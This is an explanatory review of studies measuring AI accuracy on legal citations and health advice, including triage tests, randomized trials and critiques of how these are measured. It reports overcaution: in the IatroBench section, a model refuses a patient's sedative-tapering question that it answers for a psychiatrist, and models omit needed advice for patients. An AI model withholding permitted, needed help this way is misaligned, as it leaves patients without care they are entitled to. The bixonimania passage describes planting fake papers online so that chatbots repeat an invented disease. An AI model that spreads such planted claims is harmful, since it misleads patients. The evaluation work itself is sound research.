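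Those rates are per citation, so the risk for a whole document is higher. If errors were independent, a brief with ten citations would have about a 12 percent chance of containing a hallucinated citation at the GPT-4o rate and a 49 percent chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. Newer models also put more citations in each document. Liu and colleagues suggest that newer models are harder to check because they cite less famous cases than GPT-3.5 did. But obscurity doesn't explain why GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-4o, since the GPT-4o models cited the widest range of cases and made the fewest errors. GPT-5.1 is now several versions old, so its rate may not apply to current models.

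### Real citations attached to false claims

A lawyer can catch an invented case by typing its citation into a legal database, which will return either nothing or a case with a different name. This check takes a minute, doesn't require understanding the argument, and is easy to automate.

A real case that doesn't support the claim will pass that check. The link works, the name is right, and the case is often on the right subject. To find the error, the lawyer has to read the opinion, work out what the court decided, make sure no later court has overturned it, and compare the decision with the claim. Magesh and colleagues therefore consider these errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases.

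Their examples show where each of these steps can fail:

- Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the exact opposite of what the court had held.
- It also reported that a federal appeals court had found a law unconstitutional. The defendant had argued this, and the court had rejected the argument.
- Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited a real case, without mentioning that the court in that case had struck the law down.
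- It presented a California rule on searching cars as good law and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, although *Lopez* is the decision that overturned the rule.

In the last two examples, the cited opinion does not support the tool's claim, but it does contain the law or rule the tool described. Someone who skimmed the opinion would find that law or rule and might stop reading, falsely reassured that the citation was sound.

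A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described asking the Westlaw and Lexis AI tools questions such as whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defense. The answers sounded reasonable and cited cases, but the cases often didn't support them. A count of invented cases would miss such errors. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes that tests grade whether each source supports the claim it is cited for, including whether the source applies in the right jurisdiction and at the right date.

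Automatic checkers catch invented cases more reliably than misused ones. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs and asked AI systems to find them. Their best system, built on GPT-5, reliably caught cases that didn't exist. It missed about 17 percent of the misrepresented decisions. It also missed 47 percent of the wrong page references, partly because it didn't have access to page numbers. Overall, it caught 84 percent of the planted errors but raised many false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are right, was 55 percent. If both figures describe the same warnings, about two in five warnings were right.

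A legal research tool that searches a real database will seldom invent a case, so a larger share of its errors will involve real cases. These errors may be harder to catch, because a judge who sees a genuine case on the right subject has less reason to look further. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a US federal court in October 2026 reviewed filings by someone who admitted taking legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Courts can sanction such conduct when they discover it.

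## Accuracy tests of health answers

A health answer can be true in every sentence and still leave out a medical test the patient needed. Graders therefore have to decide in advance what a good answer would contain, as well as check each claim. Doctors often disagree about what a good answer would contain, so scores on health questions depend more on the graders' judgment than scores on simple factual questions do.

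### Advice on real consultations

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test from questions that Stanford doctors had sent to specialists about their own patients. The 2026 version, also called NOHARM, has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties. Each case also has ten variants, which change details that shouldn't affect the advice, such as an unrelated illness in the patient's past. The researchers altered the records enough that nobody could identify the patients.

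For each case, the researchers listed actions a doctor might take, 4,249 in all. Three physicians from a panel of 29 rated each action on a nine-point scale from clearly harmful to clearly necessary. For a simple urinary infection, a good answer would include a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to come back. Recommending opioids or a trip to the emergency department would count as harmful. An error counted as severe only if all three raters judged it severe.

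Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent language models and four tools built for clinicians, which retrieve medical literature before answering. Their advice contained a potentially severe error in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system. The clinicians' tools had the lowest rates, with no clear differences among the four.

More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out an urgent test. Bad recommendations were rarer. In one case, a doctor asked whether a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer could continue an immunotherapy drug after a severe reaction to it. GPT-5.5 recommended canceling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro described trying the drug again with precautions as reasonable.

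The large share of omissions partly results from strict grading. A language model compared each answer with the list of actions, and it often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the missing actions were advice to the patient or follow-up appointments, which a doctor reading the answer might add without being told. But the grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another, so its strictness probably doesn't explain most of the errors.

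General-purpose models did better when the researchers explicitly asked them for complete advice, which patients may not think to do, but the clinicians' tools did worse with that instruction. This is probably because their makers had already tuned them for medical questions.

Every model's performance fell on the variants. A doctor who mentions an irrelevant old illness may therefore get worse advice than one who leaves it out. Patients may be affected more because they often can't tell which details matter.

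### Compared with doing nothing

Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical adviser who recommended nothing. Doing nothing carried a risk of severe harm in 37 percent of the cases, more than the advice of any model they evaluated. By this measure, the worst of the main systems, at 24.6 percent, was about a third less dangerous than no advice, and the best was more than 90 percent less dangerous.

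An adviser who recommended nothing would miss every necessary action, but would make a severe error in only 37 percent of cases. The other 63 percent can't have contained any action that all three raters thought it severely harmful to omit. The systems' error rates look worse when measured against only the cases where a severe omission was possible. If all their severe errors were omissions, the worst system made one in about two-thirds of those cases, and the best in about one in thirteen.

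Whether doing nothing is the right comparison depends on the patient. Everyone in these cases had a doctor who was worried enough to write to a specialist, so doing nothing was not a realistic alternative. Wu and colleagues ran a separate trial with physicians, which is a better guide to what AI adds to a doctor's own judgment. Doing nothing is a more realistic comparison for someone who would otherwise wait months for an appointment. Even then it is a pessimistic baseline, because people who do nothing today may still see a doctor when they get worse.

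The percentages aren't estimates of how many patients come to harm. Wu and colleagues chose clinically significant cases, most of them puzzling but not urgent. They tested the models mainly through programming interfaces. They also tested some clinical AI products by hand on the 100 basic cases, and these scores were lower wherever they could be compared with scores from the programming interfaces, though the two sets of tests ran at somewhat different times.

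### Doctors' questions and patients' questions

All the NOHARM questions came from doctors, and models may give patients less help. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on 22 medical problems, each worded both as a patient's question and as a doctor's. In one problem, a patient whose psychiatrist has retired has ten days left of alprazolam, a sedative that can cause seizures if stopped suddenly. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a detailed plan for reducing the dose in all ten attempts when the question was worded as a psychiatrist's, but refused in all ten when it was worded as the patient's.

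Five of the six models left out more in answers to patients than in answers to doctors. Gringras excluded the sixth, GPT-5.2, because a filter had deleted a third of its answers to doctors. The gap appeared only for advice that safety training tends to discourage, such as a schedule for cutting down a sedative. Patients were 13 percentage points less likely than doctors to get such advice when it was necessary.

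When an AI system openly refuses to answer, it tells the patient nothing false, and she knows she hasn't been helped. A partial answer is more likely to mislead her because she can't see what is missing. Gringras designed the scenarios to bring out this conflict, so they don't show how often it happens in ordinary use, but they suggest that NOHARM may understate what patients miss on subjects like these.

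Gringras also compared two AI graders, one with a doctor's list of necessary actions for each case and the other with only a general scoring guide. The second grader gave a perfect score for completeness to 81.5 percent of the answers that the first marked as harmful omissions. An accuracy test that uses an AI grader without such a list may therefore miss the most common kind of severe error.

### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

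OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health feature within ChatGPT, on 7 January 2026. Within days, a team at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested its triage, meaning its judgment of how urgently a patient needs care. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of 30 medical situations. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as blood tests and pulse.

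The chatbot answered each of the 60 scenarios under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 answers. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had already decided which levels were acceptable.

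The result that newspapers repeated was that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52 percent of emergencies. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release, likewise describes under-triage in more than half of the cases that physicians thought needed emergency care. That sounds like a finding about emergencies in general, but it rests on 64 answers about two illnesses. One is an asthma attack. The other is diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. The study's supplement gives the results for each:

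| Emergency | Information given | Answers that under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | Symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Asthma attack | With measurements | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | With measurements | 5 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta | Both versions | 0 of 128 |

The 52 percent error rate represents 33 of the first 64 answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the four classic emergencies in a supplementary analysis and left them out of the main rate. Including them would lower the rate to 17 percent. Both figures depend on which emergencies the researchers chose, so neither is the true rate. The 32 answers about the same asthma attack show that the error is consistent, but they are not evidence about other illnesses.

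The asthma answers are still worrying. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours, and four uses of a rescue inhaler had brought only partial relief. ChatGPT Health often identified the warning signs but discounted them because the patient could still speak in full sentences. For the diabetic patient, it sometimes identified ketoacidosis but treated normal kidney results as reassuring. The extra measurements made its triage more accurate overall, but in this case they contributed to it understating the emergency.

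The chatbot also overestimated urgency. When monitoring at home was the right advice, it recommended a doctor's visit in 65 percent of answers, but never a trip to the emergency department. When the physicians had accepted either of two neighboring levels of urgency, the chatbot chose a level below both in less than 1 percent of answers.

### The same cases in other formats

The prompts resembled an exam, with instructions to use only the information in the message, pick a single letter, and choose even if the chatbot would normally ask a question first. OpenAI responded that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continuously updates the model, according to the UK medical publication Pulse.

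Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format mattered. In a small first study with their own scenarios, ordinary messages improved accuracy by 6 percentage points. In one asthma case, three of the five models recommended emergency care in at most 24 percent of trials when they had to pick a letter, but in every trial when they could answer freely. From this study, they concluded in an early version of the paper that the exam format, not the models' ability, caused the failures.

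They then reran all 60 of Ramaswamy's scenarios on six leading models and got the opposite result. They rewrote the scenarios as patients might put them, keeping every fact, and a second physician checked the new versions. When a model answered in free text, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 converted its advice to one of the four levels. Both were among the six models tested, so they also graded their own answers.

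| Message and answer | Acceptable triage, all 60 scenarios | Under-triage, asthma and ketoacidosis |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, one letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, one letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The most natural format did worst on both measures. Fraile Navarro and colleagues dropped their general claim that natural conversation improves triage. They now argue that the measured failure rate depends heavily on the format. They are clearly right, since the same six models failed between 17 and 50 percent of the time on the same four scenarios, depending on the format.

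They also argue that the 50 percent figure overstates the danger. Every answer counted as under-triage was placed in the "24 to 48 hours" level, but the advice was usually more urgent. For the diabetic patient without measurements, the models typically recommended checking glucose and ketones at once, being seen the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The scale has no level for same-day care, so a grader had to choose a level that was either too urgent or not urgent enough.

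This is a good reason not to treat all those answers as dangerous, but it doesn't prove they were safe, because the plan works only if the patient follows it. The physician who judged two such answers to be safe was a co-author of the paper.

After the reply, the claim that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies no longer holds, mainly because the original study included too few kinds of emergency to support it. The asthma finding still largely holds. When the patient gave only symptoms, all six models usually chose less than emergency care in every format, including the original one. Physicians disagree about whether that was a mistake. Three on the original team thought the patient needed the emergency department at once, but the physician who checked the reply's results did not.

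The evidence on the ketoacidosis errors is less conclusive. When given measurements, the six models recommended the emergency department for this patient every time, in every format. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues used only the basic version of each scenario, without an anxious or dismissive relative or an insurance problem, and ChatGPT Health had also answered that version correctly. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself because it wasn't available in Australia. According to the original study's log, it was running on a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, so results from six other models don't rule out errors by ChatGPT Health.

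The reply also doesn't explain a fault in how ChatGPT Health handled suicidal thoughts. The tool is supposed to show a crisis-line banner when a user is at risk. For a 27-year-old who had thought of a method, the banner appeared in all 16 trials. When the researchers added normal blood test results to the same message, it appeared in none. Both versions required the same form of answer, so the answer format can't explain the difference. Ten of the 14 scenarios involving suicidal thoughts never produced the banner.

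All these results date from 9 to 11 January 2026, the product's first week. OpenAI may have fixed some of the faults since then, but a promise of continuous updates isn't evidence that it has.

### Psychiatric emergencies

General-purpose chatbots recognized most psychiatric emergencies in a larger test. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 invented cases of conditions including depression, psychosis, eating disorders and drug withdrawal. A language model wrote each case as a message from the patient or a relative. Of 415 answers about emergencies, 23, or 5.5 percent, recommended care within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. The small number of cases leaves a wide margin of error, from about 2 to 16 percent.

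In the 23 errors, the chatbots often recognized that the person was deteriorating badly. They chose the less urgent level because a familiar sign of an emergency, such as current suicidal intent, was absent. ChatGPT Health had made a similar mistake with asthma, reasoning from the danger signs the patient didn't have.

The chatbots also had to state how confident they were, and they gave a high rating in all 23 errors. But 95.6 percent of all their ratings were high, so this doesn't show that they were especially confident when wrong. Even if confidence had nothing to do with accuracy, there would be about a one-in-three chance that all 23 errors carried a high rating. Because the ratings were nearly always high, they would be almost no help to someone deciding whether to drive a relative to hospital.

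Of 786 wrong answers, 763 recommended more urgent care than the case required. The chatbots chose the right level of urgency for only 20 percent of the cases that needed attention within a week, which is worse than guessing among the four levels. The systems that missed the fewest emergencies also tended to raise the most false alarms. A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would never miss an emergency, but it would fill waiting rooms, cost some people money, and perhaps teach users to ignore it.

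Some of these disagreements may not be chatbot errors. Fifty clinicians rated the same cases, and pairs of them chose the same level only 63 percent of the time. Measured against the clinicians' ratings instead of the planned answers, the chatbots missed 8 percent of the clear emergencies.

Unlike in the asthma case, it made little difference when the chatbots could answer freely instead of choosing from the four levels. They still recommended immediate care in 96 percent of emergencies. But the messages sent to them were typically more than 550 words long and contained every fact needed for the decision, while someone in a crisis may type only two lines.

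Weilnhammer and colleagues also report that OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians, under-triaged 12.5 percent of the emergencies in the ChatGPT Health scenarios, and none when it had the measurements. That fits the NOHARM result that clinicians' tools make fewer severe errors, though the two illnesses are again a narrow basis for comparison.

### Questions that invite misinformation

Nicholas Tiller of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center and colleagues tested five chatbots on topics where false claims are already common. In February 2025 they asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. According to HealthDay (2026), two experts rated the 250 answers and judged 30 percent somewhat problematic and 19.6 percent highly problematic.

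Many headlines, including BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, combine the two categories into "half of answers". The share rated highly problematic, a fifth of answers, is more useful for judging harm, because the milder category can include answers that are incomplete but unlikely to hurt anyone.

The share of problematic answers varied widely by subject. It was 22 percent for vaccines and 26 percent for cancer, according to the medical reference service epocrates. With 50 answers on each subject, the other three must have averaged about 67 percent. This may be because reliable organizations have published a great deal about vaccines and cancer, while much online advice about stem cells and athletic performance comes from people with something to sell.

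Some questions were leading. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes one that asked how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits, which assumes it has them. People do ask such questions, and a good answer would correct the assumption. But the researchers chose questions to be difficult for the chatbots, so the 19.6 percent rate doesn't apply to health questions in general. The models are also nearly two years old.

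The chatbots' confident tone may matter as much as their error rate. They declined to answer only two of the 250 questions. When the researchers asked for scientific references, the typical list was 40 percent complete and no chatbot produced a fully accurate one, so the references were not a reliable sign of careful research.

### An invented disease

In 2024, researchers made up an eye disease called bixonimania and posted fake studies about it online. It supposedly caused red, irritated eyes in people who spent too long looking at screens. The papers named a university and a city that don't exist, and one stated that "this entire paper is made up". Within weeks, chatbots were treating the disease as real and suggesting it to users who described their symptoms, according to The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope*.

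Unlike most accuracy tests, this one could show where a false answer came from, because nobody had written about bixonimania before the fake papers. A chatbot that mentioned it when asked about sore eyes had almost certainly taken it from those papers. So these answers, like the advice to eat rocks, weren't hallucinations in the narrow sense.

False claims about an invented disease are easy to plant because no genuine page contradicts them. Planting a false claim about diabetes would presumably be harder, because a system would also find thousands of accurate pages. The experiment produced no error rate, but it shows that a few documents can be enough to put a false diagnosis into chatbots' answers. This is a concern because red eyes can have serious causes. The physicians in the ChatGPT Health study thought a painful red eye with loss of vision needed either a doctor's visit within two days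 or immediate emergency care.

A study published in the *Lancet* in January 2026 tested whether chatbots would accept fabricated medical claims. The most reliable chatbot accepted more than 10 percent of them, and the worst accepted more than half. *The Nightly* notes that these were general-purpose systems and that several companies have since worked on their health features.

### A chatbot limited to official sources

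Restricting a chatbot to trusted sources would keep out hoaxes of this kind. The US government took that approach with America.gov, which the White House launched on 29 September 2026. The chatbot bases its answers on official government sources and was developed with help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok, according to *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026).

The physician and CBS News correspondent Céline Gounder asked America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health subjects. It got some right and others wrong (Gounder, 2026, *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*). Thirty-seven questions from one doctor, on subjects she chose, can't establish how often the chatbot is wrong, but they show that official sources don't guarantee a correct answer.

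A chatbot of this kind depends on what the government publishes. Its health answers cite agencies run by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who said on launch day that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". If an agency's page were wrong, the chatbot could repeat the error and link to a government website, which most people would take as proof.

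Even a careful test of America.gov could go out of date within hours. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that on launch day the chatbot contradicted President Trump on the 2020 election, climate change and term limits, and then stopped answering some political questions. Such changes can happen without an announcement, and a researcher who repeats Gounder's questions today might get different answers to the health questions too.

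### What the patient does next

All these tests can show what a system recommends in response to a set question on a given date, and sometimes why it goes wrong, but they don't track what patients do after reading the answer. The patient with asthma may read "within 24 to 48 hours" and stay at home, or she may go to hospital anyway because she is frightened.

Researchers disagree about whether chatbots would do better or worse in real conversations than in tests. Ramaswamy and colleagues think their test was, if anything, too easy, because real patients leave out symptoms and misapply good advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that in a real conversation a chatbot can ask for missing information. In their test, 37 percent of the free-form answers asked the patient at least one question, and 60 percent made the advice depend on something the patient still had to check or report.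 They propose giving the chatbot scripted replies to its questions before grading its final advice.

A scripted user would allow a fairer test of the chatbot, but real people sometimes leave its questions unanswered or misread its advice, which a script never does. In an Oxford trial that Gringras cites, the models alone identified 94.9 percent of the medical conditions, yet people who used them did no better than a control group.

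## Randomized experiments on health and legal questions

Whether a chatbot helps or harms someone who feels ill depends on what they type, what they take from the reply and what they would have done without it. An experiment with people can cover all three, unlike an accuracy test. In a randomized experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to use the chatbot or something else. With enough participants, the groups will be similar in age, education and medical knowledge, so if one group makes better decisions, the chatbot is the likely reason.

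### The Oxford trial

In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine being the patient in one or two of ten written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache or a new mother who is constantly breathless and exhausted. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions that had influenced their choice.

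Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best level of care for each. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers counted a participant's list as correct if it included at least one condition from the doctors' combined list.

Three of the four groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before answering. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers.

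When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases on average. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5 percent of cases. The control group did better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if 33 percent of chatbot users named a relevant condition, for example, the control group's figure would be about 46 percent. The control group was also better at naming the most serious conditions.

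The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of care. About 43 percent of all choices matched the doctors', compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing. People in every group tended to underestimate the urgency.

The choice of care matters more than the diagnosis for judging harm, because someone who mistakes a brain bleed for meningitis but goes to hospital will still be examined. The trial is good evidence that these chatbots didn't help people choose care, but not that they made the choices worse. With 600 answers per group, it could have missed a difference of about 5 percentage points in either direction.

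In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Rebecca Payne, the family doctor who led the medical side of the trial, warns that asking a language model about symptoms "can be dangerous". More than half of the chatbot users chose the wrong level of care, but so did more than half of the people without a chatbot.

### Where the correct answers got lost

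Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows how many correct answers disappeared at each step:

| Percentage of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model when given the full scenario | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Mentioned in the conversation with a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Named in the participant's final answer | Under 34.5 | Under 34.5 | Under 34.5 |

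The first drop occurred partly because participants left out details. The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never gave the rest. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Other participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be causing the symptoms, which gave the chatbot little reason to suggest other causes.

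The second, larger drop occurred because participants often left a relevant condition out of their final answer even when a chatbot had mentioned it. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34 percent of these were on the doctors' list, so participants had to pick out the correct ones. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7 percent were correct. That percentage would have been much higher if they had been good at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition more often than the other two models, yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions on average.

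Part of this drop may come from the scoring. One correct condition was enough and wrong ones were not penalized, so a long list had a better chance than a short one. A participant who read about three conditions and wrote down only the most likely one could be marked wrong without having misunderstood anything.

The chatbots also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, a chatbot began with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. In another, it recommended calling both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number, though the participants were in the UK. Some participants handled such errors well, including one with the kidney stone scenario who redirected Llama 3 after it misread the symptoms. At least one other seems to have relied on the chatbot's manner, explaining that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

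The models' own errors contributed more to wrong choices of care than the conversation did. Given the full scenario, the models recommended the right level of care only 56.3 percent of the time on average, so participants who copied that advice exactly would have been wrong in 44 percent of cases. Participants' actual error rate was about 57 percent, so the conversation accounts for only about 13 points of it.

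### Two accounts of a brain bleed

In one scenario, the patient has a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours. Two participants gave GPT-4o very similar descriptions of a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

Only the participant who got the right advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. Without that important detail, a doctor might also have been less alarmed. But as the statistics blog StatsChat (2026) points out, a stiff neck is itself a sign of something very serious. GPT-4o had enough information to warrant concern and could have asked how the headache started.

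This false answer could have been fatal, but the participant had no obvious reason to doubt it, because resting in a dark room is sensible advice for a migraine. To recognize the error, the participant would have had to know that a stiff neck or a sudden start can signal something more serious, and someone who knew that would probably have mentioned the sudden start.

### How far the Oxford results apply now

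Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models they tested are now more than two years old. A member of the team acknowledges in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that a common response to such studies is that AI moves faster than academic publishing. Newer models would probably recommend the right level of care more often. It is less clear that they would reduce the loss of accuracy that occurs in conversation with users, because the 2024 models could already name a relevant condition almost every time when given the full scenario.

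The control group would also be different today. AI summaries in search results were still in limited use in 2024, but someone who searches for symptoms now may read an AI Overview before reaching the National Health Service's website. A new trial would therefore partly compare one AI system with another.

Participants were also acting out scenarios for £2.25 each, with no pain or fear of their own. A person with a real headache knows when it started without having to look it up in a text, and has a much stronger reason to keep asking questions. But panic or pain could make real patients worse at describing their symptoms. The ten scenarios covered common conditions, so the results might not hold for rare ones.

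Replacing human participants with simulated ones doesn't solve these problems. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations with the same three models. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, far more often than people did. Their scores were also unrelated to how hard people found each scenario to diagnose. These results are another reason for caution about the scripted replies that Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose.

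After the trial, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, even though they had been no better at choosing care and worse at naming conditions. A pleasant conversation may increase trust even when it doesn't improve decisions, though participants never learned how well they had done.

### Newer trials and real symptoms

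Some later evidence is more favorable to AI. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial with 68 students. Those who used a language model chose the correct main diagnosis 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without one. For one rare disease that inflames the blood vessels, the figures were 85 percent and zero.

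That is the opposite of the Oxford result, but medical students can describe a case in the right terms and recognize a plausible diagnosis. The cases were also hard enough that many students had little chance without help. The trial shows that people with some medical knowledge can benefit from a model's knowledge, but it provides little evidence about people who have none.

To address the problem of missing details, Breda and colleagues randomly assigned Fitbit users to five versions of a chatbot. The users described their own symptoms instead of invented ones. One version, based on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four were designed to draw out more information, two of them with the standard questions doctors learn to ask.

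The researchers checked whether any of the chatbot's five suggested diagnoses matched the healthcare provider's diagnosis that the user later reported. All four versions that drew out more information did significantly better than the user-led one, with 27.6 percent higher accuracy on average. The standard questions worked about as well as questions the chatbot chose. So at least some of the loss in the Oxford trial comes from how ordinary chatbots run a conversation, and developers can reduce it.

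The chatbot's suggestions were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations. This comparison somewhat favored the chatbot, because the doctors couldn't ask questions. More importantly, the study had no group without AI and scored the chatbot's list rather than the user's conclusion. In the Oxford trial, when users missed the correct answer, the chatbot had mentioned it more often than not.

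Ordinary chatbots still don't reliably ask questions before giving medical advice. In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues sent scripted patient messages to recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, 2026). In nine of 12 conversations, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered a single question. One scripted patient was vomiting and suspected food poisoning. None of the three models asked at first about long-term illnesses or medicines. The patient turned out to have diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, which can be fatal.

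When the models were also instructed to ask the most important questions before giving advice, none of the 12 conversations began with self-care advice. But only one of the three models then asked the vomiting patient about illnesses or medicines in its first reply. The test used four scenarios and no human users, so it can't show how common the problem is, but it does show that the problem persisted in 2024 models.

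A study at a Boston clinic came closer to ordinary medical care. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients described their symptoms to Google's experimental chatbot AMIE up to five days before an appointment. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90 percent of cases. A doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons.

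The study tested feasibility and had no comparison group. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the researchers excluded mental health problems. The supervising doctor corrected any errors with the patient immediately afterward, and every patient then saw a doctor or nurse practitioner. These precautions were right, but they removed most opportunities for a false answer to do harm. The results therefore support using such a chatbot to prepare for an appointment, but not using one alone at home.

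A large trial in China addresses nearly the same question as the Oxford one. It randomly assigned members of the public to use either DeepSeek or a search engine and compared their decisions with their own first guesses, according to Veeva's *the diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*. The registry entry from Huazhong University of Science and Technology lists 6,360 participants, almost five times as many as in Oxford, and a completion date of July 2025. The trial's results would be the most direct check on whether the Oxford findings hold for another model and country.

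### Doctors with AI help

Alongside their NOHARM accuracy test, Wu and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 101 US doctors in general fields such as family and emergency medicine. Each doctor wrote plans for six cases. For two they could use the internet and medical references but no AI, for two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked. This crossover design let the researchers compare each doctor's work across all three conditions.

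The doctors made better plans when they had access to AI, but they still scored lower than many AI systems working alone. The score gave credit for appropriate actions and deducted it for harmful ones, with the most weight on severe errors.

One reason is that the doctors made little use of GPT-5.4's help. Only 72 of the 101 sent it any messages, and they averaged fewer than two per case. They also left many of its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had added every suggestion, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' or GPT-5.4's alone. That is possible only because the doctors also thought of things that GPT-5.4 left out.

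Some of the omissions may not be real losses, because the same strict grader scored both the models and the doctors' plans. But in the Oxford trial, people with no medical training also dropped correct suggestions. Participants in both trials failed to benefit from true answers, which is a different problem from believing false ones.

An improvement in the average score can also hide cases in which AI misled someone. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians then saw the answer and sources from an AI system called CORA and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

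In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physicians gave up their correct answer in 17 of these, or 35 percent. This is one of the few direct measurements of how often a false answer changes someone's mind, the step called b in the harm formula. These were specialists who had already worked out the right answer, and people with no answer of their own would presumably accept a false one more often. The physicians gave up their answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought one of CORA's sources supported its answer, but in only two of the other 25.

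Chanda and colleagues had no control group, so some of the improvement could come from considering the question a second time. The comparison between supported and unsupported answers was also not randomized. Sources that seem to support a wrong answer may be more common for difficult questions, on which physicians are already less sure.

### Law students with AI tools

The best-known randomized trial in law also found that AI help improved work on average. In "AI-Powered Lawyering" (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues gave upper-level law students six legal tasks, such as drafting a persuasive letter and analyzing a complaint. For each task, each student used Vincent AI (a legal research tool that retrieves documents), OpenAI's o1-preview (a general model that reasons at length before answering) or no AI.

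Both tools improved the quality of the students' work. They also raised productivity, which combines quality and speed, in five of the six tasks. The significant gains ranged from about 38 to 115 percent with Vincent AI and from 34 to 140 percent with o1-preview.

Students using o1-preview handed in work with more hallucinations than students using Vincent AI, whose work had about as many as that of students with no AI. This fits the theory that retrieval, which Vincent AI uses, reduces hallucinations. An accuracy test would have attributed every error in the Vincent AI group to the tool, even though students without it made similar errors.

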